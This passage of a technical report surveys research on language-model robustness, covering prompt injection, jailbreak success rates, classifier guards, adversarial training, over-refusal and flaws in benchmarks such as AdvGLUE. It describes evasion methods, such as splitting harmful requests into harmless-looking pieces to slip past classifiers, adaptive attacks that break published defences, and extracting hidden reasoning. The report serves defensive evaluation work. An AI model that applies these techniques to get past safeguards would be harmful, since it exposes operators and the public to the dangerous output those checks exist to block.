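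The measure is also one-sided, because later reasoning cannot remove a malicious token that has already appeared. Whether the token does any harm depends on what the attacker wants. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants the model to act, and a model may repeat a planted instruction in its reasoning and then not follow it. The company loses nothing if the sorter does this and still gives the right label. But a secret key leaks to anyone who can read the reasoning as soon as it appears there, and so do dangerous instructions that a model works out in full before refusing to give them in its answer.

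Hiding the reasoning removes much of this risk but not all. In a public competition, testers extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models can also call external tools while they reason, so a bad step may have consequences before there is a final answer. When Wu and colleagues simulated this with Phi-4-reasoning, the model avoided an unsafe call in 100 percent of cases with a budget of 100 tokens, but in about 87 percent with a budget of 8,000. An agent that could issue refunds while reasoning would need a check on the refund itself. Attackers can also try to prolong the reasoning just to increase the operator's bill.

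### Whether robust models gain more from extra compute

Longer reasoning may help only if the model can make sense of the attacked input. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra compute helps more the closer the attacked input is to something the model saw in training. Adversarial training brings attacked inputs closer to the training data, so models that are already robust should gain the most from extra compute.

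They tested this on models that read both images and text. In the hardest test, an attacker with full access adjusted an image's pixels until the model named the wrong shape, colour or texture. The researchers added compute crudely, by repeating an instruction to trust the text description over the image. With five repetitions, the attack took an average of 7.4 steps on a model without adversarial training, up from 6.2, and 63.2 steps on the most heavily trained model, up from 25.4.

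Another test used 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool a different model. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images, without → with reasoning | Attacked images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
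| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the adversarially trained models benefit on attacked images, because only their gains pass a strict significance test. But the model without adversarial training gained 6.5 points, while the other two gained 9.5 and 11.0. With 200 images, a difference of three to five points between gains could easily be chance. The pixel attack results support their hypothesis much better than this table does.

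The table also shows that, with reasoning, the heavily trained model got fewer clean images right than the untrained one (72.5 percent against 82.0), although the two differ in more than adversarial training. Howe and colleagues saw no such loss in their text classifiers. Nobody has shown that the rich-get-richer pattern holds for language models that read only text. If it does, that would be a reason to do adversarial training before using more compute for longer reasoning.

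### Tests on models from 2026

Recent tests by Anthropic show a less consistent pattern than the early studies. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports prompt-injection tests in which an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The company's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of agents that browse the web. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded without extra safeguards against injection.

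| Test | Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47 | 40.30 |
| Operating a computer | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25 | 4.86 |
| Operating a computer | Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 3.57 |
| Browsing the web | Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 17.8 |

Reasoning roughly halved the stronger coding attacker's success against Sonnet 5, and it helped both models resist attacks when they operated a computer. The effect reversed with the earlier coding attacker, but the difference was about 24 successes against 12 in 8,000 attempts, which is too few to mean much. The reversal for Opus 4.8 is much larger, and Anthropic doesn't explain it.

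The table leaves out Opus 5's coding results because a safety filter sent more than half of its answered requests to Opus 4.8, so those results do not isolate the effect of reasoning. The September card also corrects earlier results from an outside tester, whose runs labelled "without reasoning" had used reasoning for the newest models. This is a reason to be cautious about older comparisons of this kind.

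Reasoning also helped little against a persistent attacker. The stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios when Sonnet 5 reasoned and in all 40 when it did not. If one success is enough to do damage, halving the attacker's success rate per attempt gives the operator very little protection.

Studies of other developers' models also show mixed results. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that greater reasoning effort helped OpenAI's models against one kind of jailbreak but protected several other models inconsistently or made them more vulnerable. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models as filters that flag hostile prompts. Every model did slightly better with reasoning switched off or not requested, though the reasoning budgets were small (1,024 tokens or the lowest effort setting). A company that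 screens its messages with a language model should check that reasoning improves the screening before paying for it.

In Anthropic's browsing test, the choice of model affected the attack success rate far more than reasoning did. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 31.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8, 3.70 percent against Opus 5 and 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5, the smaller and cheaper of the two current models.

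## The view that training and safeguards matter more than architecture

On the fourth view, differences in robustness, like the one between Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, come mainly from how developers train a model and what safeguards they put around it. If that is right, a company could pick the cheapest architecture that is accurate enough and rely on training and safeguards for robustness. There is good evidence that training can make one model many times more robust than another of the same design. It is harder to establish that training matters more than architecture, because the studies behind this view hardly vary the architecture.

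### Fifty-nine small models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 instruction-tuned models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. Each model was given 70 harmful questions using 12 attack methods, including asking directly. The average attack success rate exceeded 40 percent for 61.0 percent of the models, and 37.3 percent of the models fulfilled more than half of the direct requests.

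The researchers then looked for what the vulnerable models had in common. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 if two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between model size and average attack success was +0.11, which could easily be chance. Models trained on more text fulfilled fewer plain requests (−0.49) but were no more resistant to two of the more advanced attacks (+0.14 and +0.15).

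General knowledge was more strongly related to robustness than either. Models with higher MMLU scores fulfilled far fewer plain harmful requests (−0.71) but were more vulnerable to an attack that builds up over several turns (+0.54) and to one that uses an elaborate template (+0.55). Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable model can follow the attacker's reasoning, while a weak one can't and writes something irrelevant. The MobiLlama models, for example, fulfilled more than half of the plain requests but less than 10 percent of those in the multi-turn attack. That resistance isn't robustness in any useful sense, and a better-trained successor might well do worse against the multi-turn attack.

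These correlations are calculated as if the 59 models were independent cases, but seven are versions of TinyLlama and many others are close relatives. The number of independent cases is probably nearer to 15, so the correlations are less certain than they look.

### The same design with different training

Comparing models that differ only in their later training gives clearer evidence. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Some add direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. The study includes three models both with and without DPO, and the table gives their attack success rates in percent.

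| Model | Plain harmful requests | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6 → 45.7 | 41.7 → 60.5 |
| H2O-Danube-1.8B | 61.4 → 60.0 | 53.3 → 62.7 |
| H2O-Danube2-1.8B | 41.4 → 51.4 | 55.7 → 62.7 |

The average rose in all three cases. For plain requests, which were tested with 70 questions, only MiniCPM's change clearly exceeds sampling error. Wang and colleagues think the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few examples of refusal. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tulu 3, where template attacks succeeded more often after preference training. Neither result means that DPO itself is harmful, since developers can include refusals in the preference data.

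Distillation produced even larger differences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, and attacks on it succeeded 28.9 percent of the time on average. Two other models of the same size, distilled from the same family of teachers but with examples of reasoning about safety, had attack success rates of 6.7 and 1.6 percent. The comparison doesn't include harmless requests, so part of the improvement might come from refusing too much.

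### Checking the result on size

The main exception to the finding on size is the StableLM family. Its two 1.6-billion-parameter versions fulfilled 75.7 and 61.4 percent of plain harmful requests, compared with 18.6 percent for the 12-billion version, which Wang and colleagues included for comparison. The correlation covers only models of up to 5 billion parameters, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from much larger sizes. But Qwen3's 14-billion version had an average attack success rate of 40.6 percent, about the same as the 4-billion version's 40.5 percent. Even in StableLM, one kind of elaborate jailbreak succeeded more often against the 12-billion version than against either small one.

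An earlier study, *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), tested 13 models of up to about 4 billion parameters and three of 7 or 8 billion. Only one of the 13, TinyLlama, fulfilled more than half of plain harmful requests, and ten fulfilled less than 15 percent. These results differ from the later study's partly because the earlier one did not test StableLM, H2O-Danube or SmolLM. The questions and the model that judged the answers also differed. MobileLLaMA-1.4B fulfilled 30.8 percent of plain requests in the earlier study and 77.1 percent in the later one. The headline shares are therefore weak evidence about small models in general.

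Yi and colleagues concluded that larger models were safer, especially against jailbreaks. Their results table supports this only weakly. Among the 13 small models, the rank correlation between size and jailbreak success works out at about +0.1, almost the same as in the later study. In the Qwen2.5 family, jailbreak success rose from 34 to 42 to 50 percent as the models grew. The three larger models averaged 25 percent, against 31 for the small ones, but Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest rate of any model, 7.4 percent.

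They also found that distillation had a large effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fulfilled 47.4 percent of plain harmful requests, while Llama3-8B fulfilled 5.9 percent.

Together, the two studies support the claim that training matters more than size, at least among small models, but not the claim that it matters more than architecture. Wang and colleagues tested only standard transformers and deliberately excluded Mamba and RWKV, which both have a fixed-size memory. They also describe their analysis as largely observational, because developers rarely disclose everything that differs between two models. A buyer can conclude that two transformers of equal cost may differ greatly in robustness, but not that a model with a fixed-size memory would match a transformer with the same good safety training.

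### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Training a model to be more robust may also make it less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some tasks a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust, however much data and compute the developer has.

Suppose the company's model only has to decide whether a message is a genuine refund request (y = +1) or not (y = −1). One reliable signal, perhaps whether the message cites a real order, points to the right answer 95 percent of the time. There are also d weak signals, such as small choices of wording, each of which is barely better than a coin toss. In the notation of the proof,

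x₁ = y with probability p = 0.95, otherwise −y

x₂, …, x_(d+1) are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With 10,000 weak signals and η = 0.03, each signal alone is right about 51 percent of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√d = 0.01, so it is right 99.9 percent of the time. An accurate classifier will therefore rely heavily on the weak signals. But an attacker who can shift each signal by 2η = 0.06, far less than its natural variation, can move the mean of the average from 0.03y to −0.03y. A classifier that uses only this average is then wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

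The theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then accuracy under this attack is at most

p / (1 − p) × δ

which is 19δ when p is 0.95. A classifier that is right on 99 percent of ordinary messages can be right on at most 19 percent of attacked ones.

This is because an attacked message can look exactly like an ordinary message of the other kind. A genuine request whose weak signals the attacker has flipped looks the same as an ordinary non-request whose reliable signal happens to be wrong. A classifier can get the attacked message right only by getting its ordinary lookalike wrong. These lookalikes make up 5 percent of ordinary messages, so a classifier with only 1 percent error can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It can therefore get at most a fifth of their attacked counterparts right. Those counterparts make up 95 percent of attacked messages,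 so a fifth of them is 19 percent of all attacked messages. Making the errors on other ordinary messages would gain the classifier less.

At 96 percent clean accuracy, the limit on accuracy under attack rises to 76 percent. A classifier that ignores the weak signals gets 95 percent on both clean and attacked messages. Lowering clean accuracy by four points, from 99 percent to 95, therefore raises the limit under attack from 19 percent to 95.

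Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real tasks need not be like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two such images differed by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while robustness tests usually let attackers change each value by at most 0.031. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate, and an attacker who moves an image by less than r can't change which class is nearest. The classes in the theorem overlap, so no such classifier exists for them.

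This proves only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. To build it directly, a developer would have to know where every possible image of each class lies. The training methods that Yang and colleagues tested still lost accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8 percent accuracy on clean images and 0 percent under attack, while the most robust combination, which included a standard technique against overfitting, gave 84.7 and 52.3 percent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the same technique nearly eliminated the loss. One robust model reached 95.2 percent on clean images and 55.2 percent under attack, compared with 95.9 and 2.7 percent after ordinary training. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off to the training methods, which the SVHN result makes plausible.

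Neither argument applies directly to text, where adding the word "not" can change the correct label. Adversarial training mostly preserved clean accuracy in Howe and colleagues' text classifiers.

### Refusing harmless requests

False refusals are a common side effect of safety training in models that write free text. The model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon, because it resembles a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both false refusals and compliance with harmful requests in 21 open models. The table gives some of their results, in percent, on OR-Bench, a collection of requests that sound harmful.

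| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Across all 21 models, the rates of refusing harmless requests and fulfilling harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Airavata refused the most harmless requests and still fulfilled many harmful ones, while Qwen did well on both. A buyer therefore doesn't have to accept frequent false refusals in return for safety on plain requests. However, Wang and colleagues found that smaller Qwen2.5 models, which refused most plain harmful requests, often failed against elaborate jailbreaks.

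Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that later training shapes safety behaviour more than architecture does, because error rates were fairly stable within each model family. But models in a family usually share both their design and their developer's training methods, so this stability doesn't show which of the two matters more. The difference between families was also not statistically significant. The table has better evidence for their conclusion. DeepSeek-R1-7B has essentially the same architecture as Qwen-2.5-7B but different training, and it fulfilled nearly 30 percent of harmful requests, compared with 0.16 percent for Qwen.

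Small details of the training data can matter a lot. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. They changed only the answers between versions. In one version, each answer began with a stock refusal and then explained the problem. In another, they kept only the explanation.

Llama-3.1-8B properly answered only 39 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set designed to provoke false refusals, when trained with the stock refusals, and 71 percent when trained without them. Mistral-7B improved from 49 to 75 percent. Compliance with plain harmful requests rose by up to 6 percentage points on some tests, while the average success rate on four jailbreak benchmarks fell by one point for both models. Scores on general tests hardly changed. Kim and Kim think the stock phrase teaches a model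 to react to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. Their change adds nothing to the cost of serving the model, so at least some of the helpfulness apparently lost to safety training is lost because of careless training data.

Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in coding-related security tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but Anthropic also found more false refusals in those tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released a month later, consistently gives safe answers to harmful single requests and has one of the lowest false refusal rates among recent models.

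### Adding robustness with a separate classifier

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and add classifiers that block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes two. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the output as the model produces it and can stop it partway. The researchers trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed.

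Anthropic reported that its safeguards reduced jailbreak success from 86 to 4.4 percent. They also increased computation by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, but Anthropic acknowledged that the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation.

Attackers later got past the two guards by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but needed 50 percent more computation than the original pair. They offset the extra computation by checking in two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and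 passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computation.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, and turns the sum into a probability of harm. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

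| System | Added compute (original pair = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of compute. If the original pair added 23.7 percent, the final system should add about 0.8 percent, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 percent. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic advertises an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but in the newer study the original pair refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The two-stage system without a probe also refused less than the final version.

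The gain in robustness is also uncertain, because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the original pair and one in 198,000 against the final system. At the original rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in the second test, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models. Still, no tester in the second programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions, despite more than 1,700 hours of effort.

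These guards cover only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most traffic has nothing to do with, and this helps keep false refusals rare. Broader safeguards can do more damage. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that its cautious safeguards would intervene in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, with the older Opus 4.8 answering instead. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent with the safeguards active. An average over all users can hide a severe loss for people who work in sensitive fields. Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1, though its safeguards still intervene more readily than those of Opus 5.

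A weapons classifier would not help the company with the customer messages against an advertiser who disguises spam as a complaint. A guard against that would amount to a second classifier for the same messages. It might catch some of the main classifier's mistakes, particularly if it were trained differently, but the company would have to pay for both.

### When the guard is larger than the model

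A data centre can spread the cost of a guard over many users, and the guard is usually much smaller than the model it protects. On a phone, the guard may be larger than the model. Yi and colleagues protected four models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters with Llama-Guard-3-8B, which checks prompts before they reach the main model. It reduced the success rates of two jailbreaks from between 20 and 80 percent to at most 2 percent. However, the researchers used the same guard model to judge whether answers were harmful, so the test may have missed attacks that exploit its weaknesses.

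At 4 bits per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 GB and this guard takes up 4 GB. The guard also needs about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as the model to read each prompt. Keeping both in memory on an 8 GB phone would leave little for the operating system and other apps. The phone could load them one at a time, but the user would have to wait. Sending prompts to a guard on a server would avoid this, but the user would lose privacy and offline use, which are often the reasons for choosing a small model.

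A smaller guard fits more easily but protects less. Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3-1B roughly halved the success of most attacks, but reduced that of one elaborate template attack by only 2 percent. Filters that need less compute had other weaknesses. One that looks for unnatural text stopped almost all attacks that append strings of odd characters, but did nothing against fluent persuasion. Another splits words into unusual tokens to disrupt attacks. It worked against many of them, partly by making the request unintelligible to the model, and it could do the same to harmless requests.

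A linear probe would add almost no memory or computation, but Cunningham and colleagues tested theirs only on large Claude models, and a small model's internal numbers may separate harmful from harmless requests less reliably. A user who controls the phone can also switch off any guard on it, so guards on a device are better suited to stopping prompt injection by outsiders than jailbreaks by the owner.

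Adversarial training doesn't require running a separate guard model. Wang and colleagues applied it to three of the most vulnerable small models, and the average attack success rate fell from 58 to 10 percent, but the success rate of the multi-turn attack barely changed. If the company put an assistant on its customers' phones, this kind of training would be much more practical than an 8-billion-parameter guard, but the company would still need another defence against attackers who work up to a harmful request over several messages.

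## Whether robustness tests can rank architectures

The four views rely on very different tests. A model's score on any of them may reflect its architecture, but it also depends on the choice of examples, the attacker's effort and the prompt. AdvGLUE, the set Fan and Tao used, matters most because the claim that efficient designs are as robust as transformers relies mainly on it.

### The construction of AdvGLUE

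*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used automated attacks to alter ordinary sentences from GLUE. Such an attack needs a stand-in model, or surrogate, because it keeps the changes that push that model towards a wrong answer. The surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. These are older transformers that read a sentence in both directions at once, while most of the models in this report read from left to right and generate text.

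The researchers then discarded about 90 percent of the successful attacks. They kept a word-level example only if it fooled all three surrogates, it changed at most 15 percent of the words, and at least four of five human annotators still gave it the original label. For film reviews, 62 percent of successful word-level attacks failed to fool the other surrogates, 16 percent changed too many words, and 12 percent failed the human check. The human check matters because an attack that turns a good review into a bad one has changed the correct answer, so a model that changes its label is right. The researchers did not apply these filters to the human-written examples, which came from existing collections, including templates that test negation and arithmetic.

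Wang and colleagues published a small part of the collection and kept the rest as a hidden test set, which developers can use only by submitting a model.

| Examples | Public set | Hidden test set |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 148 | 1,420 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 78 | 422 |
| QNLI, passages and questions | 148 | 968 |
| MNLI, inference | 283 | 1,864 |
| Human-written examples within these four tasks | about 83 | 747 |

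Fan and Tao do not specify whether they used the public or the hidden set. GLA's score of 65.2 percent on film reviews can't come from a single pass over the 148 public examples, since 96 correct answers would give 64.9 percent and 97 would give 65.5. They may have used the hidden set, averaged several runs or made another arithmetic mistake. Any estimate of sampling error therefore has to cover the sizes of both sets.

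### Attacks aimed at other models

Every word-level example in AdvGLUE fooled all three surrogates, but when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again with a different random seed, it got 50 to 60 percent of those examples right. Fan and Tao's models differ much more from the surrogates than this RoBERTa does, and word-level attacks on them succeeded only 5.5 to 6.5 percent of the time.

The overall scores follow the same pattern. DeBERTa, the strongest model in the original AdvGLUE tests, averaged 93.6 percent on clean versions of these four tasks and 58.6 percent on the adversarial ones, a degradation of 37 percent. Transformer++ had a lower clean accuracy but a degradation of only 15 percent. A plausible explanation is that attacks on BERT and RoBERTa transfer poorly to Transformer++, which is unlikely to be more than twice as robust as DeBERTa. A different selection of examples could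 also contribute.

Poor transfer affects all three of Fan and Tao's models, so it doesn't automatically favour the efficient ones. But only Transformer++ shares softmax attention with the surrogates. If that similarity helps the attacks transfer, the test is biased against Transformer++. Word-level attacks had their highest success rate against Transformer++, but by no more than a percentage point.

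Wang and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that ELECTRA, which had different pre-training from the surrogates, averaged only 41.7 percent on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.2. This is weak evidence that the attacks would transfer to a model with a fixed-size memory, because ELECTRA is a transformer built much like BERT. Its low average also comes entirely from MNLI and a smaller inference task, where its accuracy was only 15 to 23 percent. It matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three tasks.

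Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the general problem in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models to filter easy examples out of test sets, and found that the ranking of the evaluated models could change with the model that did the filtering. They also ran smaller experiments on two sets, one of them ANLI, that people had written to fool a particular model, and found that these examples lowered that model's score disproportionately. ANLI is one of the sources of AdvGLUE's human-written examples, and Chen and colleagues used it to compare mixtures of experts with dense models.

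### How much could be chance

On AdvGLUE's 148 film reviews, a score of 63 percent has a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, calculated as it was earlier for quantized models. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 5.6 points. The table gives GLA's lead over Transformer++ on AdvGLUE in percentage points and in standard errors of the difference. As before, the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two standard errors.

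| Comparison | Lead in points | Standard errors, public set | Standard errors, hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (65.2 against 61.5 percent) | 3.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Average of the four tasks | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Human-written examples (32.2 against 17.1 percent) | 15.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

On a set the size of the public one, the lead on film reviews would be five or six reviews, too few to establish a real difference. Even with the hidden set, that lead would be borderline, as would the lead in the overall average.

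The lead on human-written examples is more likely to be real, but the calculation treats the examples as independent, and many come from a small number of templates. A model that misunderstands a template may get every example based on it wrong. If the 83 public examples contained only as much information as 40 independent ones, the lead would fall to 1.6 standard errors.

Even a real difference may come from training rather than architecture. In the original AdvGLUE tests, RoBERTa was right on 38 percent of the template examples about negation and time. The same model fine-tuned with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, was right on 67 percent. That 29-point difference is nearly twice GLA's lead.

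### Hidden gradients

A test can also overstate robustness when the attack doesn't suit the model. Many white-box attacks use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error. The attacker follows it step by step towards an input that fools the model. Rounding can stall the attack by making the gradient zero. For example, if a model rounds both 2.30 and 2.31 to 2, changing one to the other has no effect. The model then gets a high robustness score, even though inputs that fool it still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

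Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one leading conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adapted attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. To attack defences that used rounding or similar operations, the researchers ran the model normally but replaced that operation with a smooth approximation when they calculated the gradient.

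Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack isn't working properly. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. An attack with many steps should beat a single-step attack, and an attacker who may change the input without limit should always succeed. If a test violates any of these expectations, its robustness score is probably too high.

Some quantized image classifiers show the first of these signs. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) describes a 2-bit model with 71.0 percent accuracy under a white-box attack but only 61.6 percent under a black-box attack. With a different activation function (the simple operation between layers), accuracy was lower under the white-box attack, as expected, at 48.9 percent versus 59.4 percent. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) reports the same reversal in networks with binary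 weights. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) attributes the masking to rounded activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Models with only their weights rounded showed no apparent robustness.

This research undermines Fan and Tao's suggestion that MatMul-Free LM resists word-level attacks because its design obscures gradients. Ternary weights alone would not hide the gradient, because multiplying an input by −1, 0 or 1 either lets small changes through or removes them predictably. The model's layers normally round activations too, which could cause some masking, but an attacker could then prepare the attack on an ordinary full-precision model and transfer it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that such transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized models than against dense ones.

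The difference between MatMul-Free LM and Transformer++ may also be due to chance. MatMul-Free LM's word-level attack success rate was one point lower than Transformer++'s. The hidden set has about 2,400 word-level examples for these tasks, and even with all of them, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors.

### When the attacker adapts

Defences for language models have often failed against attacks adapted to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed attacks or weak automated ones. The retest used automated attacks adjusted to each defence, and more than 500 people competed to break some of them. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences.

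One of the defences trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in its data. Attacks on it succeeded 2 percent of the time on a static benchmark and 96 percent of the time when they were adaptive. The most resistant of four filters that screen for hostile text let 71 percent of attacks through. On a selected group of scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

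Nasr and colleagues tested defences, not architectures, and they caution that their figures are not comparable across defences because they kept each defence's original benchmark. But if adapting an attack can raise its success rate against a model from 2 to 96 percent, a difference of a point or two between architectures on a static test is very weak evidence of how they would compare under a serious attack.

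If nearly every adaptive attack eventually succeeds against every candidate, the success rate no longer distinguishes them, and testers have to compare how much effort the attacks require. Even then, different attacks can produce different rankings. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. A gradient attack succeeded on 36 percent of harmful requests against the ordinary model and 67 percent against the safety-trained one. When another language model reworded the requests instead, the rates were 98 and 75 percent respectively. Both models have the same architecture, and the margins of error were at most two points, so neither architecture nor chance can explain the reversal.

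For a company whose attackers can only send messages, the rewording attack would be the more relevant of the two. If it runs an open-weight model, it should consider both attacks.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. Comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate would fail the first condition, however many patients took part. Robustness studies often make a similar mistake by comparing success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently 5 percent of the time, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once about 40 percent of the time. A model tested with one attempt per request would then have one-eighth the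 attack success rate of an identical model tested with ten.

The second condition often fails because another language model judges whether an answer is harmful. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style of writing, the test can show a difference in robustness that doesn't exist. A larger sample would only make that difference look more certain.

### The system prompt can change the ranking

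Most deployed models also receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator. Jailbreak tests usually leave it at its default. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested seven open models with system prompts that gave them different personalities and had nothing to do with safety. They prepared each attack against the default model and used the same text under every prompt. The table gives success rates in percent for one of the three attacks, on 50 harmful requests.

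| Model | Default | Open | Conscientious | Extraverted | Agreeable | Neurotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88 | 84 | 76 | 80 | 72 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |

The smaller Llama-2 model looks more robust than the larger one with the default prompt, but far less robust with the conscientious prompt. The default difference is only one successful attack against seven, which could be chance, but the 44-point difference with the conscientious prompt is more than five standard errors. Similarly, the two Llama-3 models are almost level with the default prompt but 42 points apart with the extraverted prompt.

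No personality prompt was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious prompt raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points in this test, but by only 4 points with a second attack and not at all with a third. Rewording a prompt also changed the results. The attack success rate against Llama-2-13B was 6 percent with the original agreeable prompt and averaged 18 percent across ten paraphrases of it.

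Ordinary role prompts had similar effects. Park and colleagues tested 15 that users had shared online, such as instructions to act as a translator or a teacher, on Llama-2-13B. The attack success rate changed by between −10 and +50 points. All seven models in the study are fairly old transformers, and fixed-state models might respond differently. But a company should test each candidate with the system prompt it plans to use, and a study that ranks architectures should test them with several system prompts.

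### An experiment that would isolate architecture

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would need to match the models' size, pre-training data and fine-tuning examples. They would also need to give each design the same number of trials to find good training settings. Fan and Tao used identical settings for all three models, which may favour whichever design those settings suit best.

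Each model also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because the standard errors above cover only the choice of test questions. Suppose accuracy under attack varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With five runs per architecture, the standard error of the difference is

√(3² / 5 + 3² / 5) = 1.9 points

A 3.7-point lead like GLA's on film reviews would then be borderline even with unlimited test examples. With one run per architecture, the standard error would be 4.2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 3.7-point difference at these accuracies, an unpaired test would also need about 2,700 examples, nearly twice as many as the hidden film-review set has.

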